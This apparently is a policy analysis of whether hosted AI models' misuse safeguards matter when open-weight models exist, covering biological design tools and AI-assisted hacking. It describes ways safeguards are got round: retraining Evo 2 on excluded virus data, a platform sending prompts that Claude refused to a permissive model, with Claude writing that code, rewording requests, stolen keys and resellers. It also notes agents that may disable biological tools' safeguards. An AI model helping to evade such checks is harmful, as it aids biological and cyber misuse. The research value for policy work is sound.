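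Biological models are cheap to build and run compared with chatbots. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, and universities develop the great majority of publicly documented ones. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. A company that restricts its biological model may therefore soon face an open competitor from a university.

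### How open the riskiest tools are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two often-cited figures from separate surveys: 61.5% of the leading biological AI tools with high potential for misuse were fully open source, and only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard.

The 61.5% comes from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, published in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes its method. The researchers found 1,131 tools, 890 of them through a literature search and the rest through experts and targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 to represent eight categories, such as protein engineering and predicting the properties of pathogens. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its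 maturity and availability.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up). The 61.5% is therefore eight of the 13 Red tools, and reclassifying one would change it by nearly eight percentage points.

Availability also counted towards the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable restricted one. The figure therefore can't show that dangerous tools are more open than others. But someone intent on misuse needs only one suitable tool, and eight of the tools rated Red were fully open.

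The 3% figure appears to come from a 2025 Epoch AI database of more than 360 models. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov report that fewer than 3% of these models had safeguards such as data filtering or access controls, though the most capable models tended to have more.

Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its researchers searched academic databases, screened roughly 34,000 candidate papers with language models, and checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. They found safeguards on 3.2% of the models, but more than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose chatbots. Without the chatbots, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Only about one of those 17 filtered requests or answers during use, which is the main safeguard on hosted chatbots.

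Few of the unprotected models are likely to be dangerous. Almost half of the models in the survey design proteins or small molecules, mostly for purposes such as drug discovery, and the Global Risk Index rated 51% of even the leading tools as needing no immediate action. The 61.5% figure also overstates how open the field is. Epoch AI found that 58% of models came with the code to run them, but only 23% came with their weights.

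The newest tools are becoming more private. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company related to Google DeepMind, credits much of its latest design system's improvement to data and methods it has not published. Outsiders cannot use that system, so for many tasks the best tool a misuser could get is still an open one, such as the protein-design program RFdiffusion3, and no provider can refuse requests to use it. That could change if more companies sell access to strong private models through websites, as a growing number already do for biological design.

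### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers of open biological models leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. As intended, the released model was poor at predicting how mutations affect such viruses.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, November 2025) tested how well this exclusion holds. Its framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model handles the sequences of human viruses and how well it predicts the effects of mutations and how deadly a virus is. The paper applied it to a version of Evo 2 before and after further training on the kind of data its developers had left out.

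The further training quickly restored some of the missing ability. The gains carried over to closely related viruses that the model had not seen, but much less to more distant ones. Wei and colleagues also found that the released model already contained some useful information about viruses, although its ordinary output did not show it. They concluded that excluding data is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

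The restored ability was still limited. The correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. An older public protein model trained on unfiltered data scored slightly higher, so the exclusion had mostly kept Evo 2 from doing something that another public model could already do. Wei and colleagues mainly tested one model, and the exclusion might be more or less effective in others.

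Excluding data works best when the data are hard to get elsewhere. The viral sequences missing from Evo 2 are in public databases, so a person with the right skills could add them back, though until recently few people had those skills.

### GovAI's argument about coding agents

Researchers used to divide the biological risks of AI in two. Chatbots "raise the floor" by helping novices, and biological models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), April 2026) argues that coding agents are blurring this division. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision.

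Righetti and colleagues describe three ways such an agent could matter. It could operate a biological model for someone who doesn't know how, and help that person undo safeguards such as data exclusion. Later agents might also speed up creating new biological models for harmful purposes.

Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, tested whether an agent could help undo a safeguard by using Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat an earlier experiment that had retrained Evo 2 on human viruses. The work took one weekend, compared with several weeks for the biologist who ran the original experiment. Claude Code did not refuse any request or ask what the work was for.

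The comparison exaggerates the agent's contribution, because other researchers had published useful training code in the meantime. Lukosiute also knew how to train AI models, which most people don't, and had to help when the agent repeated an earlier mistake and wasted about eight hours of training.

The retrained model did not improve much either. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each position. Guessing blindly among the four letters of DNA would give a perplexity of 4. On viruses the researchers had kept out of the new training data, the median fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a difference that could be due to chance. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model adds little risk, since other public models are better at the same tasks. They worry that a more dangerous model might one day depend on the same kind of safeguard.

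The experiment also shows a gap in hosted safeguards, because Claude's did not withhold any help with this task.

### Are open-weight agents good enough?

If the biological model and the data excluded from its training are both freely available, the main obstacle, at least for people who can't program, could be getting an agent to do the work. A hosted agent's refusal would then matter only if open-weight agents were clearly worse at the same work.

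The best evidence comes from RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). It compared four hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with three open-weight ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. When asked which of 53 tools would perform a given function, six of the seven models were right more than 80% of the time, and the open-weight models did about as well as the hosted ones. All seven did worse on questions that described a particular biological goal, with many scores between 30% and 70%.

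Lee and colleagues also had the models operate two tools, one that predicts the effects of viral mutations and one that designs proteins. Models that attempted the tasks often succeeded, but few did so every time. On a design task with a harmless fluorescent protein, the open-weight models were competitive with the hosted ones. Many failures came from small mistakes that even someone new to the tool might have caught by checking the work.

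Lee and colleagues caution that these basic tasks were too easy to show whether hosted models are better at biological design as a whole. GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent lead on the DNA-screening task described in the previous section is one sign that they are.

In RAND's tests, the models differed far more in how often they refused than in ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 usually refused tasks involving viral proteins, or their providers' filters blocked the tasks, while the open-weight models rarely refused anything. Someone with harmful aims would therefore have done better on these basic tasks with an open-weight agent than with the two strictest hosted ones. Lee and colleagues also consider the refusals easy to get around, because a user could leave out the details that reveal a risky purpose.

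Retraining a biological model is mostly a software job, so the general lag is probably a fair guide to when open-weight models can do it. More time than that has passed since GovAI's experiment in March 2026, so the best open-weight models can probably now do what Claude Code did that weekend. However, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with an open-weight model.

Hosted agents' refusals thus do little to stop someone from finding, running or retraining an existing biological model. They may still leave people without useful help on harder work, such as combining several tools into a long design project or building a new model. Righetti and colleagues want providers to test for this kind of help and offer the riskiest of it only to verified users. Stricter safeguards would also hinder well-meaning users, and NTI's interviews suggest that the existing ones already often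 do.

A hosted provider can also watch the whole project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, explains in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that warning signs may be spread across the programs an agent runs and the data it opens, and may not appear in any single request. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into biological tools. If the agent is an open-weight model on someone's own computer, there may be nobody to notice this.

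### Designs still have to work in a laboratory

The main objection to these worries, made in *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, is that protein-design software poses no risk until somebody makes the proteins. Many designs also don't work when scientists make them. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* attributes this partly to training data that overrepresent a few well-studied organisms and proteins, which makes models less reliable on unusual ones. RAND's agents designed some proteins that looked similar in shape to the originals, but nobody made them to see whether they worked.

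Failed designs waste effort because someone has to make and test each one. If one design in a hundred worked, a person would need to test about 70 to have an even chance of finding a working one. An agent can produce 70 designs easily, but testing them takes a laboratory and people who know how to use it. Most of the novices in the laboratory trial described earlier failed at tasks that needed no new design.

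The objection is weaker for someone who already has a laboratory, and AI-generated designs do sometimes work. Zakaria cites an experiment in which researchers used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made some of the viruses and found that they could kill *E. coli*. These viruses don't infect people, and predicting how a human virus would spread or cause disease is much harder. NTI reports that biological models still generalise poorly, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations.

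Automation could make the laboratory less of an obstacle. GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, in a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. NTI's experts say such laboratories can still automate only particular procedures, not the range of work a human researcher does. They expect systems that repeatedly design, test and retrain to become important in two to five years.

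For now, an agent helps most with people who can do laboratory work but can't use the software, which is the kind of user RAND had in mind. A complete novice still couldn't do the laboratory work, and a computational biologist can already run the tools, though an agent would save time. An agent may well be what RAND's kind of user lacks, but an open-weight one can probably give them the basic help they need.

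If data is the main limit on expert design, even a much better agent would add less. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 would cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware, while the protein data it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to collect. They think data may also strongly limit harmful abilities, but are unsure. They therefore recommend restricting new datasets on dangerous pathogens, which would hinder both hosted and open-weight agents.

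They also recommend mandatory screening of DNA orders, because a supplier can check an order no matter which model helped design it. A bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2026 would require such screening. But screening that looks for similarity to known threats can miss redesigned sequences, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, upgraded screening tools catch only some of them.

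## Whether blocked users move to open-weight models

An open-weight model weakens a hosted model's safeguards only if blocked users switch to it. Some may switch within minutes, while others may give up, reword the request, or return to the hosted model through someone else's account. Most of what is known about their choices comes from hosted providers, which can't see what users do after they leave.

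### Five cases from biology

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It leaves out their names, institutions and countries, but calls them working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. The cases therefore show how working scientists respond to being blocked, and a terrorist might respond differently.

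In the first case, from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers knew that blocked requests annoyed their customers, so they had it send a competitor's more permissive model any prompt that Claude would refuse. They later wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

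This is the report's clearest case of displacement. The developers set up the competitor's model for everyone, so no scientist had to find or run another model. But Anthropic doesn't say whether that model was open-weight, and the platform kept using Claude for requests Claude didn't refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and Claude helped edit more documents from the same chikungunya research.

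Splitting the work like this greatly reduces how much help a user loses to a safeguard. In the invented example from earlier, the best hosted model gives 80 points of help on a task and the best alternative gives 60. Suppose a project has ten such tasks and the hosted model blocks two of them. A user who abandons the hosted model gets 600 points instead of 800, while one who sends only the two blocked tasks elsewhere gets 760. The safeguard could still stop the project if its success depends on the blocked tasks, and providers do try to block the most dangerous steps.

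The second researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, kept using Claude. Classifiers on the stronger Claude models blocked this work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given.

Sonnet 4 was about a year old by then, while open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by about four months on general benchmarks, so the researcher could probably have gotten better help from an open-weight model. The researcher may not have known this or thought it worth the trouble, in which case the safeguard removed more help than the earlier formula predicts. Or the researcher may have used an open-weight model as well, which Anthropic could not have seen.

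The other three cases show little about whether blocked users switch models, because Claude's safeguards mostly didn't block the work and the researchers had little reason to switch. In the third, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier did not block it because the project focused on weakening the virus. In the fourth and fifth, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop research on new compounds.

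All five cases did involve a different kind of block, Anthropic's regional restrictions. The users got around these to use Claude, even though they could have downloaded an open-weight model without hiding where they were. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These scientists seem to have responded to the regional restrictions by getting Claude through resellers.

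### Hackers who kept using Claude

Anthropic's cyber cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include two groups that used Claude when they could have used China's best open-weight models. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations and used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products.

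Several criminals used stolen API keys, which let software run on a paying customer's account. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organizations for a month using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key to attack other organizations for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

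Open-weight models have fewer advantages for someone with a stolen Claude API key. They cost much less per hacking task than Claude normally does, but the thief pays nothing for Claude. The activity also appears under the key owner's name, which helps hide the thief's identity.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The groups responsible for such activity used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. By June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as good at single hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 had been in February. GLM-5.2 was therefore probably a close substitute for some of these groups' work, but they didn't switch to it.

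*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an earlier and much larger Anthropic study, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to a standard catalog of attack techniques. People used Claude to develop malware on 560 of the accounts (67%), and to move between machines inside a victim's network on only 54 (6.5%). The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

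Open-weight models could probably have done much of this malware work, as one already had for the hackers behind LameHug. Many of the 832 therefore seem to have chosen Claude for jobs that didn't require it. The study can't show how common that choice is, because it covered only Claude users. Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts whose activity they couldn't describe in enough detail, and they don't report what anyone did after the ban.

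### Better models or missing evidence?

People may put up with resellers and repeated bans because hosted models are better or easier to use. If so, safeguards withhold something that misusers want, and every ban makes them spend time or money. But most blocked people may also have left for private models, in which case providers see only the few who stayed.

A provider can't tell from its own records whether banned users gave up or switched to open-weight models. Suppose it bans 1,000 hackers and sees 100 return through resellers. If the other 900 gave up, the bans worked well, but if they are now running open-weight models on their own computers, the bans did little to stop them.

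Some people who think they have switched from Claude to another model may still be getting answers from Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. It says DeepSeek did much the same. Anthropic competes with both companies, but if it is right, counts based on which service people say they use will overstate how many have left Claude. Requests can't be forwarded this way when people download the weights and run the model privately.

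### What investigators have found

Security companies that investigate attacks can see attackers' use of models that Anthropic can't monitor. In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had left their AI systems exposed on the internet. The groups mostly used Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED article. CrowdStrike could examine them because of this carelessness rather than a provider's report, so its sample should be less skewed towards Claude than Anthropic's.

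Two of the four groups used fairly simple software to direct the models and still broke into numerous organizations. CrowdStrike concluded that such campaigns are limited mainly by the budget for tokens, not by the difficulty of the engineering (Geller 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). Tight budgets should make cheap open-weight models more attractive, but they do the same for stolen keys.

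Cisco's security researchers studied prompt logs left on hackers' machines. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports that most of the hackers got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. One hacker, however, abandoned a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes the models in use as mostly closed, which is to be expected because the logs came from cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Codex.

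The best real-world example of a hacker moving away from American models comes from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which examined files that a hacker in China's AI agent had accidentally put online. The hacker had set up Claude Code but used it only for connection tests and similar checks, and had apparently tried OpenAI's Codex as well. DeepSeek ran the automated attacks. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model.

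That is plausible, but the hacker could also reach DeepSeek directly, while the American models required a proxy. Unit 42 also says the brief tests are consistent with someone comparing products. The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so the company could still have noticed the attacks. None of the automated attacks succeeded, mainly because of how the targets were set up, so the case doesn't show what the hacker lost by not using a stronger model.

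Most of the hackers in these investigations persuaded hosted models to help, so they had little reason to switch. That they stayed is weak evidence of what they would do if the safeguards held. When safeguards did hold, people usually moved to more permissive models. The chikungunya platform, the hacker in Cisco's logs and probably Unit 42's hacker did so, while the bird flu researcher fell back on weaker versions of Claude. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, especially since investigators tend to publish the striking ones, but they suggest that more people would move if hosted safeguards became harder to get past.

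### What criminals discuss

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums and read about 3,200 of them closely. After late 2024, forum users increasingly complained that ways around the mainstream models' safeguards were hard to find and soon stopped working. Many turned to offline open-weight models, whose weaknesses nobody can fix after release. But these models were generally much less useful, slower and demanding to run. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale.

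This is fairly good evidence that blocked beginners lacked an attractive substitute at the time. But the posts that Hughes and colleagues quote end in late 2025, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then.

Other forum studies also find more interest in getting around hosted models' safeguards than in leaving those models. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, found that more than 77% of over 7,400 underground posts about AI concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports a study in which ChatGPT appeared in 52.5% of the threads that mentioned legal AI products, DeepSeek in 27.9% and Claude in 19.7%. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 61 threads, so the gap between DeepSeek and Claude may mean little. Some participants liked local models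 for their privacy and lighter restrictions.

Forum posts are a better measure of what people need help with than of which models they use. People using a model that never refuses, for example, don't need to ask how to get around refusals. Check Point Research (2026) adds that more capable hackers leave far fewer traces in open forums, so forum studies are most likely to miss the people best able to run a private model.

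The underground market serves demand for both open-weight and commercial models. ReliaQuest, another security company, describes criminals shifting to uncensored open-weight models as well as manipulating commercial ones, and Sophos has seen sellers offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokered keys. ThreatDown (2026) traced criminal AI services to legitimate suppliers, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Customers of these services may not know which model they are using. If one supplier blocks a service, its operator can switch all the customers to another supplier, as the chikungunya platform did.

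People with lawful purposes have no reason to hide a switch to open-weight models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open ones, sometimes Chinese. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, sees local and open-weight AI as the future for hobbyists who modify their own devices, now that AI companies have restricted this kind of work. Cisco Talos suggests that security teams consider sending refused prompts to an unrestricted local model. The chikungunya platform did something similar. Skilled attackers could do the same, but they would be much less likely to announce it.

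### The cost of running a large model

Open-weight models are free to download, but the best ones are hard to run. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports one expert's view that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require so much expertise and computing power.

Memory is a large part of the problem. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fill about 2,000 gigabytes. A high-end gaming graphics card has around 32 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H200, a card for data centers, has 141. It takes 15 H200s to hold the weights alone, and in practice 16, in two linked servers, to leave room for the text the model is working on. Compressing the weights to half a byte each halves the memory needed but usually lowers the quality of the output somewhat. Many very large models use only a small share of their parameters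 for each token, which saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may use different ones.

Someone could rent the cards instead of buying them. At an illustrative $3 per card per hour, 16 cards would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, but most lone offenders couldn't. The renter would also have to split the model across the machines and keep it running. One person's requests would leave most of the capacity idle.

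Inference providers remove most of these costs. They share hardware among many customers and charge by the token, so a customer needs only an account and software that can connect to the provider. This is why open-weight models can be cheap per hacking task even though they are expensive to run privately. Transmit Security, a security company, argues that convenience often matters more to criminals than benchmark results. For someone already using a hosted model through an API, switching to a hosted open-weight model can be about as easy as changing a few settings.

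Customers of an inference provider give up some privacy, because the provider can log their prompts and perhaps identify them from their payments. The provider may also offer only the developer's original version of a model, so someone who needs a version without refusals may still have to rent machines. But if one provider bans a customer, another can supply the same model, possibly with fewer checks, whereas a user banned from Claude has to find a way back to Anthropic's servers.

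High hardware costs are more likely to lead many blocked users to a company that hosts open-weight models than to make them give up. That company could, in principle, see their activity. Complete privacy still requires either expensive machines or a much smaller model.

### How to find out

Inference providers hold some of the missing evidence. If Anthropic and OpenAI shared details of banned accounts with them, such as payment information, the providers could count how many banned users became their customers within a month. A high count would confirm that people switch, but a low count wouldn't rule it out, because some people would have changed their identities or moved to private machines.

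Seized computers could fill that gap, since they would also contain private models. The best sample would be people the police caught for reasons unrelated to AI, because those caught through a provider's report would nearly all be users of hosted models. Investigators could note every refusal in the surviving logs and whether the person then reworded the request, opened another account, started another model or stopped. If seized computers showed far more open-weight use than appears in providers' reports, much of the apparent loyalty to Claude would be due to Anthropic's inability to see what people do with other models.

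When a provider suddenly tightens its filter in one field, researchers could also check whether requests in that field jump at inference providers over the following days, and compare them with requests in a field where the filter stayed the same. They could also look for a jump after the release of a strong open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If misusers prefer hosted models mainly for their ability, many should switch once an open-weight model catches up, but the release should make much less difference if they prefer hosted models for convenience.

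Researchers could also give volunteers a harmless but difficult task, have a hosted model refuse part of it for a randomly chosen half, and let everyone use any other tool. This experiment would measure how many people switch tools, how long switching takes and how much worse their work becomes. Volunteers wouldn't have a criminal's motives, so the results would be a better guide to casual misusers than to determined ones.

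## What a lead of a few months is worth

Where hosted models lead and their safeguards work, misusers must wait for an open-weight model to catch up. By the earlier formula, that wait is about as long as the lag. Its value depends mainly on how much defenders can finish before it ends.

Hosted models have almost no lead in writing abusive messages, phishing emails or propaganda, so nobody gains time to prepare. A lead in voice cloning is slightly more useful, because a bank that identifies callers by voice could switch to another check within a few months if it knew that convincing clones were about to become free. Controls on bomb-making ingredients usually need new laws, which tend to take longer to pass than open-weight developers take to catch up.

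### Finding and fixing flaws first

A lead of a few months is probably worth most in hacking, because developers can repair software quickly. AISI found that the models best at cyber tasks have consistently been hosted ones, and it argues that this creates "preparation time". A provider can give such a model to defenders while its safeguards keep attackers out. The defenders can then find and repair flaws before a similar open-weight model arrives, leaving attackers fewer to exploit. OpenAI's October 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, makes the same case for a "defender's window". A repaired flaw normally stays repaired, so even a short lead could make software permanently safer.

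Defenders with early access do find flaws. Fasano and colleagues credit 10,000 to Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla used the same model to search for flaws in Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a malicious web page. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that such flaws are very hard to find with fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs) and that AI analysis covers the sandbox much more thoroughly.

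That search didn't find everything. In November, about half a year later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. Some may be in code written since the spring, but a stronger model can also find flaws that a weaker one missed. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each generation of models.

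Defenders also need time to get the repairs onto people's machines. Suppose they find flaws at a steady rate during a lead of L months, and need d months to repair each flaw and install the repair. The share they close before the lead ends is (L − d)/L. With a five-month lead, an organization that needs one month closes 80% of the flaws in time, one that needs three months closes 40%, and one that needs five closes none. A seven-month lead would raise the three-month organization's share to 57%, but cutting its delay to one month would raise it to 80% even with the five-month lead.

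Some delay in patching is hard to avoid. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that IT teams often have to test an update in case it crashes their systems, and that many updates require downtime. Most attacks already exploit known flaws that the victim hasn't patched.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

Fixing a flaw can also show attackers where it was. Developers of open-source software such as Firefox often publish corrected code before users receive the update, an interval called the patch gap. Until recently, turning a fix into an attack within that interval took considerable expertise.

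Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build such exploits alone. For each Firefox version, the model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer, using only information available when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

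The $1,000 excludes set-up costs, and the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the same approach may now be harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers spent around another $100,000 on them.

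Hosted models could already do this kind of work in the spring. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and another 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. Its first rough Windows exploit took 31 minutes, according to Axios. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off. By October, an attacker could do similar work on Firefox with an open-weight model.

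This makes slow patching much more dangerous. An organization that took three months to install an update used to be exposed mainly to skilled attackers, but now many more people may be able to attack it. Each new fix also gives attackers another clue, so defenders who use a hosted model's lead to find thousands of flaws could leave the slowest organizations worse off for a while. The flaws existed anyway, though, and open-weight models would have found some of them. People who install updates within days gain from the head start, but a hospital that needs months may not. Ament and colleagues do not say whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall.

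They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A fix published just after one release could be public for seven days before the next, so an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have five days to use it.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His point is fair, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. A year with few serious attacks would be much better evidence that something other than the model's ability is limiting attackers.

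### Biology has no software update

A lead of a few months gives less lasting protection in biology than in software, because nobody can send out a patch against a new virus. But a few defenses are quick to set up. DNA suppliers could start screening orders, or screen them more strictly, within months. Governments could buy masks that factories already make, and researchers could hold back new datasets on dangerous pathogens.

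Most other defenses take years. The COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but even so, Britain did not authorize the first one until about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A year after that, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Better ventilation in public buildings, routine monitoring for unknown pathogens and spare vaccine factories would also take years. A four-month lead covers about 7% of a five-year building program.

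Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a plan for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to threats early. Anthropic could finish this work within a typical lead of a few months, but governments would then have to build what it recommends.

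A delay is worth something even if nobody uses the time to build defenses. Suppose, for illustration, that free access to some future model raised the chance of a deliberate epidemic by one percentage point a year, and that such an epidemic would kill ten million people. Delaying access by four months would avoid a third of a percentage point of risk, or about 33,000 deaths on average. That would justify a lot of inconvenience to legitimate users, though the real numbers could be far lower.

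Open-weight models are about level with hosted ones on routine laboratory questions, so for some biological knowledge there is no lead time left. Hosted models' remaining lead is mostly in rare expert knowledge. This favors starting on the slow defenses now over waiting for a hosted model to cross another threshold.

### Whether the lead will last

Barry's October estimate of six to seven months for cyber describes a gap that open-weight developers, hosted developers and governments can all change.

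An open-weight developer can lengthen the gap by delaying the release of its weights. In August 2026 Zhipu said it was delaying GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reported. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

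The two-week delay matters more as a precedent than for the time it added, which lengthened the gap of about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 by roughly a tenth. Two weeks is long enough to release two browser updates, but many companies would not have finished testing and installing them. Zhipu had also added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but those don't come with the weights. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after release.

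GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly an open-weight developer can catch up on a particular skill. Zhipu built it by further training GLM-5.2 rather than starting from scratch, which raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article says Zhipu had aimed to make the model better at discovering flaws and had not intended such a large jump in exploiting them.

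The US government is trying to lengthen the gap by limiting Chinese developers' access to computing power. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for tighter controls, says these developers smuggle American-designed chips, rent chips in overseas data centers and distill American models. It cites White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said Moonshot had used chips in Thailand and distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

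A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers the overseas data centers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to the overseas data centers entirely.

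The lag grows by a day for each day without a better open-weight model, so going from six months between releases to twelve would add about three months to the average lag. That assumes each release starts out equally far behind and that no other developer releases a better open-weight model in between, though one probably would. In early December, Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the best hosted models, compared with three for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so even if every Chinese developer had stopped publishing weights, the general lag would have been about six months.

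Hosted developers could also shorten their lead by slowing down to make their models safer, as OpenAI's blueprint suggests they should be ready to do, unless open-weight developers slowed down too. Rules that slowed open-weight developers could preserve the lead, but the rules so far focus on closed models. The Next Web reported last summer that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk covered certain closed models but not yet open ones.

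### What refusals cost defenders

Preparation time is useful only to defenders who can use the best models. Refusals can stop defenders from using them, as happened in July, when Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack on its servers.

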